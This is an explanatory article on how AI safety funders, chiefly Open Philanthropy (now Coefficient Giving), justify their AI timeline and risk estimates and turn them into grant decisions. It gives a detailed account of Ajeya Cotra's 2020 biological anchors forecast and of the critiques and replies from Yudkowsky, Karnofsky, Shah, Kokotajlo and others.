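# How AI safety funders justify their AI timeline and risk estimates, and how others dispute them

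## The funders, the terms, and how a probability enters a grant decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Private donors have paid for a large part of it. Most of the harm they worry about lies in the future, so funders have had to guess when AI powerful enough to cause it will arrive and how likely that arrival is to end in catastrophe. A few funders have published such estimates or paid other people to make them. Some critics have called the estimates far too low, and others far too high.

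### Who the funders are

The central funder in this history is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff, so Open Philanthropy's employees choose the causes and investigate the grants. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the organisation's total giving at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. Much of that went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

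In AI safety, though, the organisation gives far more than any other funder. The field was tiny when it arrived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). MIRI's staff have generally thought the danger greater and harder to avert than Open Philanthropy's staff did. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had put $330 million into the field and become its main grantmaker, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025 and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, about $60 million. Adding up the bulletin's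 rows for that year gives Coefficient roughly 70 percent of the total, though its figure covers only public grants and some money appears in two rows.

Because Coefficient controls so much of the money, a belief its grantmakers share about AI timelines can determine which kinds of projects exist. A researcher whose plan needs fifteen years to produce results has few other places to seek funding if Coefficient expects to run out of time in five.

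The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed another funder, the FTX Future Fund, which in 2022 offered large prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund closed when his exchange collapsed that November.

### What the forecasts are about

Most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts concern *transformative AI*. The organisation's co-founder, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He knew this left a lot to judgment, so he added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would do:

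- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages in 2016.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core that drives such a transition by itself.

Others have used the term "transformative AI" more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) is partly a complaint that some writers mean changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean something far more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note clarifying that it meant an extremely large change and conceding that its view of the odds was "very contentious".

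*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human level. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most such work. Transformative AI is mostly a looser concept. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should usually expect transformative AI before AGI, so two forecasts with different dates may be consistent if one is for transformative AI and the other is for AGI.

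A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the year in which some stated level of AI arrives. People usually reduce it to its *median year*, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that the event has happened, which leaves out how widely the probability is spread. Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval starts in 2027 and ends after 2050. Ord's own median, for a somewhat different threshold, is 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years away. The two medians are eight years apart, but the two men take mostly the same years seriously.

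A *risk estimate* is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. It can be conditional or unconditional, and confusing the two causes a good deal of false disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that someone builds AGI by 2070, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if that happens. Her conditional estimate of 20 percent is consistent with her unconditional estimate, which is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent, counting only AGI built by 2070.

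Agreement on the overall risk can mislead in the same way. One person might think AGI by 2070 is 60 percent likely and has a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, while another thinks it is 10 percent likely and has a 60 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. Both arrive at an overall risk of 6 percent. They would want to fund quite different things, because the first expects AGI to come by 2070 and mostly go well, while the second thinks it probably won't come by then but would probably be catastrophic if it did.

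### What counts as a funder's view

A sentence such as "Open Philanthropy expects transformative AI by mid-century" could be based on any of three facts, and writers on all sides treat them as interchangeable.

The probability used in a grant decision may rest on one employee's conclusions. Open Philanthropy published long studies by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, each under its author's name. When it listed these writings in October 2024, it warned that they did not represent an institutional view on AI and that "no such view exists."

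It may instead rest on the range of opinion among the staff, which is wide according to the same notice. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, spent years on the organisation's global health work. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls initially doubting that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

The assumption behind a grant need not match anyone's best guess. Coefficient Giving has a Short Timelines Special Projects team, led by Claire Zabel. According to Coefficient's page on Zabel, the team finds and carries out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Its members only have to think the chance of that is large enough to prepare for, even if they don't believe it will happen. Berger describes Coefficient's AI giving as a whole as a spread of bets on work that looks good across many different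 futures.

The 2024 disclaimer is fair to the researchers who wrote the studies, since they disagreed with one another. But someone still has to divide the budget, and any division puts more weight on some futures than on others, whether or not anyone writes the weights down. The confusion also began with the organisation itself. Karnofsky's 2016 post has "Our Views" in its title, but he gives its central number, at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, as his own belief, and then uses it to explain the organisation's priorities.

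### From a probability to a grant

Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes on three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much good extra money could do). Probability is considered under importance. Berger told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety, though it seemed strange at the time, because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This is expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a 10 percent chance of something enormous can outrank a certainty of something moderate.

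Once Coefficient Giving has chosen a cause, its grant decisions mostly don't involve explicit calculation. It acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when the goal is something like a lower chance of catastrophe, which can't be measured directly. Staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Beliefs about timing enter earlier, when staff judge which intermediate goals seem worth pursuing, and not through a formula that converts a median year into a grant size. For example, a programme for high-school students makes much more sense if there are fifteen years left than if there are two.

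Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that timelines are short and an 80 percent chance that they are long. Grant A does 10 units of good if timelines are short and 1 unit if they are long. Grant B does no good if they are short and 3 units if they are long. Grant A has the higher expected value, 2.8 units against 2.4, but a funder who planned only for the median year would choose Grant B, because the median falls in the long case.

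| | Short timelines (20%) | Long timelines (80%) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 | 1 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Grant B | 0 | 3 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |

The funder chooses Grant A even though it thinks long timelines are four times as likely as short ones. Its median year falls well inside the long scenario, and an outsider could not use that year to predict which grant the funder will choose.

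The result is also fragile. The two grants break even when the chance of short timelines is about 17 percent, so at 15 percent B is the better grant. Nobody can tell 15 percent from 20 percent in a matter like this. The result is just as sensitive to the guess about effects. If A does 7 units of good in the short scenario instead of 10, B is again the better grant.

### Why grants might do more if AI comes soon

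The example assumes that A does a lot of good under short timelines. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave an early formal argument for expecting this of real grants. He split the future into AI "soon" (within 20 years) and AI "later" (20 to 70 years away). In his model, the value of a little extra work on either problem is the unconditional probability of facing it times the chance that the extra work solves it if it arises.

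Cotton-Barratt then assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one more researcher is proportional to one divided by the total. If AI comes later, many more people will have worked on safety by the time it matters, so one more person today makes less difference. People today also have a clearer idea of what would be useful for AI that arrives soon. He collected guesses at three ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and multiplied the medians. These were 0.22 for the probability of AI arriving soon relative to later, 1.5 for how much more clearly people today see what would help if it arrives soon, and 10 for the total effort on the later scenario relative to the sooner one. The product is about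 3.3, so extra work on AI that arrives soon comes out around three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less likely.

He built a second model to favour the later problem instead, which it does by about half. In it, work done now attracts more work in future, and that growth has longer to compound if AI comes later. He thought the truth lay between the two models and drew only the weak conclusion that people might be neglecting the early scenarios.

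Eleven years later, the same reasoning appeared in *Multiplier*, a newsletter that Coefficient Giving lists as the work of its AI staff. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) started with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess about when the decisions that matter most for AI's effects will be made. Levin then weighted each period by its leverage, meaning how much a given effort would achieve if those decisions were made in that period.

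| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier for leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The period with the smallest share ends up counting most, entirely because of the multipliers in the middle column. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal staff survey, and he acknowledges that they may be "totally wrong".

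Leverage may also be higher in later scenarios, particularly for people who contribute money. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It grants that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, but it also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, which the other calculations leave out. Two researchers each guessed at the chances of escaping other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing all power. Assuming no AI takeover, one found the 2035 world worth 29 percent more than the 2027 world, and the other 54 percent more. To prefer the early scenario, someone has to expect to cut takeover risk by at least that much more in it. Experienced researchers who can start at once may well be able to do so. Funders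 probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years, and Forethought advises them to concentrate on scenarios nearer 2035. Its researchers also warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

### The worry that this can justify anything

A high enough leverage estimate can make even a very unlikely scenario outweigh all the others. If the chance of short timelines in the example of grants A and B is cut to 2 percent, grant A still wins as long as its defender claims that it does a little over 98 units of good in that scenario. The defender can answer each argument for a lower probability by claiming more leverage, which, unlike the probability, nobody else is trying to estimate. Writers on AI risk call this temptation conditioning on "comfortable improbabilities", which means planning as if some unlikely but convenient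 state of affairs were real. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, an essay that urges people facing bad odds to look for the scenarios in which they can still win, concedes that its own advice carries this risk.

Cotton-Barratt's model contains a partial answer, because its largest multiplier comes from a stated mechanism, the ratio of total effort on the two problems. To get a factor of 1,000 from that ratio, someone has to claim that the later problem will receive a thousand times as much work, and others can judge whether that is plausible. He concluded that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude, but the guesses he collected were much too scattered to establish that limit. Multiplying the lowest answers to his three questions gives a ratio of about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. A funder could defend nearly any split of the budget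 by choosing a ratio within that range.

Ord uses the same argument to support work that takes longer to pay off. He gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps roughly 80 percent of its expected value. Founding a research field or an organisation can also have very large effects if there is time. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it.

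Experience will do little to settle who is right about leverage. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that someone who works on a scenario with a 1 percent chance will usually seem in hindsight to have wasted their effort, even if the bet was sound. Campos and Schiff observe that if no catastrophe comes, it is hard to tell whether any particular grant contributed to that outcome. Dates are easier to argue about, because a forecast of what AI will do by a given year can be checked when that year arrives, and a forecaster who builds a model to produce it has to state inputs that others can dispute one by one.

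## The 2020 biological anchors report and the objection to its method

Critics have examined Ajeya Cotra's forecast more thoroughly than any other written at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (usually called Bio Anchors), Cotra (2020) asked when an AI project would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. Nobody knew how much computation that was, so she took her guesses, which she called anchors, from biology. One was based on the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood.

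The model has four inputs:

- the computation that training would take with the methods of 2020
- how fast better algorithms reduce that amount
- how fast computation gets cheaper
- how much someone would spend on a single training run

The computation a project needs in a given year depends on the 2020 requirement and progress in algorithms, while the amount it can buy depends on prices and budgets. The forecast is the first year in which a project can buy as much as it needs. Cotra was very unsure of the 2020 requirement, so she spread her probability over many possible values, which gave her a range of possible years.

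### How much computation training would take

Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Scott Alexander summarizes the reasoning in his blog post *Biological Anchors* (2022): the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is roughly equivalent to one FLOP. Cotra guessed that the AI software of 2020 was less efficient than the brain, so she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second.

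That is only the cost of running the model. Training costs far more, because a neural network learns by working through an enormous number of examples and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, a little each time. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, Cotra estimated that a model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then used this formula:

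training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. Training requires K × P^0.8 examples, where K is about 1,700. She derived both K and the exponent from theory and from earlier results in machine learning. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. H may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, and could be years for running a company.

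If the horizon is one year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the central values give:

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Her own median for long horizons is 10³⁸. The two figures differ a little because she multiplied whole probability distributions, not central values.

Cotra used the same formula to suggest why no AI in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model that would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she used, which is more than a model that learns video games would be worth to anyone.

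She was less sure of the horizon than of any other input. She thought it could be anything from one second to several years, and because the requirement is proportional to H, that range alone makes the requirement vary by about eight orders of magnitude. She expected a long horizon because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and AI training was far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar had trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft play, while a professional player needs a few years. Animals' ability to learn evolved through selection over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods.

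There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward steps that they expect to help later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A long chain of reasoning may break up into short pieces that a model can learn separately. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might be most of what a model needs to learn. She divided the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate anchor.

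### The six anchors

| Anchor | What the estimate starts from | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
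| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The lifetime figure starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She then adjusted all the anchors. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, and she thought that if a run of that size or somewhat larger could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP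 and assigned less probability to everything up to 10²⁷. This affected the lifetime anchor most, raising its median to 10²⁸.

To estimate the computation done over the course of evolution, she reasoned that nearly all the animals alive at any time have been tiny, so she used a nematode as the average ancestor. This small worm's nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ of them alive at once for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

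The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than searching through brains directly. Genomes are much smaller than the brains they grow into (about 750 megabytes for a human). Cotra doubted that researchers could soon copy this process. A mouse's genome is about as big as a human's, so on this anchor her video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and nobody had managed to build one.

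She chose the weights by judgement and wrote that they depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She considered the long-horizon anchor a cautious default and gave an 80 percent chance that it, or one requiring less computation, would be enough. Adding the evolution anchor brings the total to 90 percent. For the remaining 10 percent, where even evolution's computation would not be enough, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

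### When someone could pay for it

For progress in algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a program needed 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012 to reach the same score at recognising images, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on something as broad as transformative AI and assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years. She had researched this input least, and her estimate of it later proved the least accurate.

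The research group Epoch AI listed Cotra's remaining assumptions in a 2022 guide to the report. She assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run reaches about $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the largest country's annual output. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

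This example of how the inputs work together uses only the medium-horizon median and assumes that US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the training run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300 quadrillion | about $1 million |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $590 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $1.1 trillion | $180 billion |
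| 2050 | 3 × 10³¹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $73 billion | $510 billion |

The budget first covers the cost of the run in about 2044. Until the early 2040s, the three trends together make the run about 2.6 times more affordable each year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years. After that, algorithms and budgets have both reached their limits, so the same error moves the date by more than seven years.

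When Cotra combined all the anchors, she got a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. The curve flattens late in the century because of the ceilings. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, the evolution anchor alone reaches 50 percent only around 2090 and then stays there, because by then only economic growth still increases what a project can buy.

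In the post that released the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra wrote that the numbers were "very much in flux", did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors, and she asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. She also addressed a narrower question than the one people wanted answered. She asked about one enormous model trained in one run, though she thought that transformative AI might well come from many systems working together. She expected her forecasting model to overstate the chance of very early dates, because regulation or another bottleneck could get in the way, and to understate the chance later in the century, by which time researchers might have found quite different routes.

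### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, Yudkowsky (2021), the founder of MIRI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique written as a play in which he argues with earlier forecasters and an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. It opens in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, based on his estimate of when computers would match the brain's computing power. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, although, as Alexander points out, Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which reached his projected level in 2008, and his figure for the brain is within a factor of 100 of Cotra's.

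Cotra could answer that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky accepts this point but objects that Moravec did not know how an AI would use computation, and so had no grounds for expecting it to need the same amount as the brain. Cotra added the computation for training, but her method would not reveal whether she had missed another factor.

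Yudkowsky's next premise is that brains and AI systems use computation differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know roughly how brains and chips use energy and the two have little in common. We know much less about how either turns computation into intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance is no reason to expect them to need the same amount of computation: "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Alexander gives a more absurd example, in which a Victorian notices that the Moon travels through space, plots the growth of ships, and predicts space travel for the year when ships are as big as the Moon. With a little fudging, this method also gives 2052.

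Averaging guesses works when each is a rough measurement of the same thing and the errors partly cancel. Cotra's six anchors, which draw on nematodes, genomes and childhoods, may not measure the true requirement at all. If they don't, a weighted average of them won't either, and a wide spread of probability only makes the result look modest. David Roodman raised concerns about how Cotra combined the anchors before Yudkowsky did. He reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* gives the draft's "ecumenical" approach as his main criticism.

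The spokesman in the play protests that the model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replies that new methods do more than reduce the computing power that old ones needed. If better algorithms had only halved that requirement every two or three years, he argues, then techniques from 2006 should be able to match anything deep learning had done by 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power, which he considers obviously false.

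This objection supports more uncertainty about the date, but it doesn't show that an estimate of 2050 is too late. A new paradigm might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec imagined. Yudkowsky admits this and gives a separate argument that the estimate is too late. He places training somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which an efficient learner learns a great deal from little data. He expects new methods to move training closer to childhood and so reduce the computation it needs. He refuses to give dates of his own, but concedes that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050.

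He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2052 estimate was 32 years ahead. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett tested the law by fitting a line to a collection of past forecasts. The line did not fit the law well until Barnett dropped every forecast for a date after 2100, and then the median forecast was 25 years ahead. This is weak support for the law, and it depends on excluding the forecasts that fitted worst.

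### What the replies rescue

Holden Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy within weeks. Alexander quotes his answer to the point about watts. Karnofsky said he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect's brain uses, and if no better measure were available. He thought something like this was true of computation.

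This answers part of the objection well. By 2020 there was evidence that neural networks improve predictably with more computation, and nobody had similar evidence for watts, so it was sensible to plot progress against computation. But Cotra still needed the anchors to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require, because the trend doesn't show this.

Karnofsky noted that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and he thought it a mistake to be confident that a new paradigm would replace it by 2040. Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, went further. He thought new methods mostly come from having more computation to experiment with, so even a forecast that tracks only computation captures much of the progress in ideas.

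Some evidence came from chess, where Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, compared a modern program with Fritz, the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation than Fritz used. Modern hardware brought a gain of well over a thousandfold, so it seems to have mattered more. But nobody can make 1995 software play at the 2015 level by giving it more computing power. The value of better algorithms therefore depends on whether programs have already reached the target level. Cotra used progress towards an old target to predict progress towards a new one, and Yudkowsky's criticism of this holds up well.

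Yudkowsky's expectation of a new paradigm has been less accurate so far. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that nothing big enough to count as one had appeared, and that progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable. He still credited Yudkowsky with getting the direction right, because Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something else before 2050, and deep learning did succeed.

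Karnofsky also defended a more modest reading of the report. In his 2021 summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had called it the most informative forecast he knew, while warning that its many uncertain assumptions counted against it. In a follow-up, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. The argument for treating it as a bound is that training one gigantic model is a crude way to build transformative AI. If that would work, and someone can afford it by a certain year, transformative AI should be possible by then, and any cleverer method would only make it possible sooner.

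Read as an upper bound, the report is much less vulnerable to Yudkowsky's argument, because people would adopt a new paradigm only if it worked better than the old one. The bound still fails if the crude way doesn't work at all, which Cotra thought about 10 percent likely. It is also very loose, since the anchor that makes the fewest assumptions about human cleverness doesn't reach even odds until 2090. Nor does it help a grantmaker choose between 2030 and 2050, the choice they would most like help with. For that, people went back to the median, which is most vulnerable to the objection.

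Alexander ended his 2022 review with a half-hearted endorsement. He accepted that natural and artificial devices usually have efficiencies within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and that more computation fairly reliably brings progress. Given those two assumptions, he wrote of the report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". The report hardly changed his mind, though, because expert surveys and forecasting sites had already led him to expect AI at around the same time.

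### Kidneys, leaves and solar panels

The whole comparison with the brain rests on the first of Alexander's assumptions. Cotra drew on a short study by Christiano of human inventions and their natural counterparts to estimate how much less efficient than a brain an AI model might be. Human-made devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as the natural version and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She also compared existing AI models with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, and settled on a factor of ten. Because a bigger model also needs more training data, each tenfold increase in model size raises the training requirement about a hundredfold.

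Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who once worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, thinks this comparison is both the best answer to Yudkowsky and the shakiest part of the case. In a December 2025 comment under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he addressed the question of why AI should need anything like the brain's computation when it works so differently. He replied that people have tried this style of reasoning on cases where they know the answer, and it "kinda sorta works", though he called this "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". Like Churchill on democracy, he defends forecasts built on computation only as the worst method except for all the others that people have tried.

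He is skeptical of the claim that, at any given time, human technology lags behind nature by about the same factor in every field. He knows of little support for it beyond Christiano's eight pages. He would believe it more if someone fixed in advance which quantities to compare and explained why brain size should correspond to network size, when one could also compare the computation that goes into training each. He would also want to see more devices compared, and the same comparison made for 1950 or 2000, because if the claim is right, the gap should have closed at about the same speed in every field.

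A few months later David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, raised a related problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* (2026). The devices on the list included dialysis machines (much worse than kidneys), solar panels (better than leaves) and a computer chip. Most of these have nothing to do with how good machine learning algorithms were in 2020, so Schneider-Joseph argued that the same list would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

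If he is right, the model's starting point is partly arbitrary. Cotra treated the brain comparison as a measure of AI in 2020 and let algorithms improve from there. Someone who had made the same comparison in 2000, and assumed that algorithmic progress halved the compute requirement every two years, would have reached a requirement for 2020 about a thousand times lower than hers. The brain comparison gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress limit how far this could move the final date, but she chose those by judgement as well.

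The comparisons in the list change over time more than Schneider-Joseph suggests. Alexander noted in 2022 that solar panels had been several orders of magnitude worse than nature only a few decades earlier. This doesn't make the comparison sound, though, because if solar panels have caught up with leaves while dialysis machines are still far behind kidneys, the gap varies greatly between fields and Shah's condition isn't met.

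Another commenter pressed Shah on how to treat an argument that is both crazy and the best available. The commenter thought such an argument only works out one unlikely possibility in detail, so it should hardly change anyone's overall view. Shah answered that he gave the framework a middling chance of being a good way to think about the subject. He added that when people start with almost no information, even a poor argument with some connection to reality can reasonably change their views a lot. And because doing nothing is also a choice, they have to act on some belief.

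Yudkowsky maintained in the same discussion that "I don't know" is better than many wrong statements. But he had given some indication of his own timeline, which is hard to avoid when objecting that a date is too late. One participant pointed to a half-serious bet from 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and to a 2022 tweet that implied a similar date.

### Kokotajlo's 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo endorsed the method of Cotra's report but disputed its inputs. He called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. In a review on the page of *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared it to a climate model rather than a line extended through past temperatures, and argued that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation of it. Yet he thought that Cotra had set the computing requirement much too high and that it might fall faster than she projected.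 He changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate, and later recalled getting a median of about 2030.

Yudkowsky took this as proof of his point. He asked why forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it, if biological anchors can produce 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo readily agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Neither of them can prove much about which came first for Kokotajlo, but others can see what they would have to change in the model to get his answer.

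In the medium-horizon example, the 2030 training run costs about 100,000 times more than anyone would spend. Most of that gap disappears if the short-horizon anchor is right, because its requirement is 3,000 times lower. Much of the rest disappears if the requirement halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition, and if progress in algorithms has no ceiling. With those changes and Cotra's original prices and budgets, the run becomes affordable in about 2032. A reader could therefore nearly reach Kokotajlo's date using numbers from Cotra's report, which gives the short-horizon anchor a 20 percent weight and starts from the 16-month halving time before lengthening it.

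Alexander had tried something similar in 2022, and the model looked much more robust. He changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth, and assumed faster progress in algorithms and slower progress in hardware. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But the changes partly cancelled, because faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier while smaller budgets and slower hardware progress made it later. Someone who thinks Cotra was too cautious on every point will get a very different year.

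A model with this much freedom can still be useful if it shows people what they disagree about. Two people who feel that AI is ten and thirty years away may find, after filling in the spreadsheet, that one expects algorithms to improve twice as fast as the other does. They can settle that within a few years by looking at the data. Users also have to put numbers on their intuitions about prices and budgets, which can be checked the same way.

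By contrast, nobody can measure the 2020 requirement until someone has trained a transformative model, and even then the run will have used later methods. Cotra's medians for it run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, and she preferred one part of that range to another mostly because of her judgements about horizons. For this input, the spreadsheet does mostly return what the user already believed. One participant in the 2025 discussion found it odd that Kokotajlo credited Cotra, since his later models seemed so obviously not to build on hers. Once a user has replaced her anchors with a personal estimate, only the calculation of when the supply of compute will meet the requirement remains, and that calculation doesn't depend on biology.

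Karnofsky, who had argued the point with Kokotajlo years before, wrote in the same discussion that he now thought Kokotajlo had been "more correct in that exchange". Shah agreed that Cotra's dates had been too late, but he thought this was because her model left out how AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative.

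## Why the 2050 date moved: later models and better data

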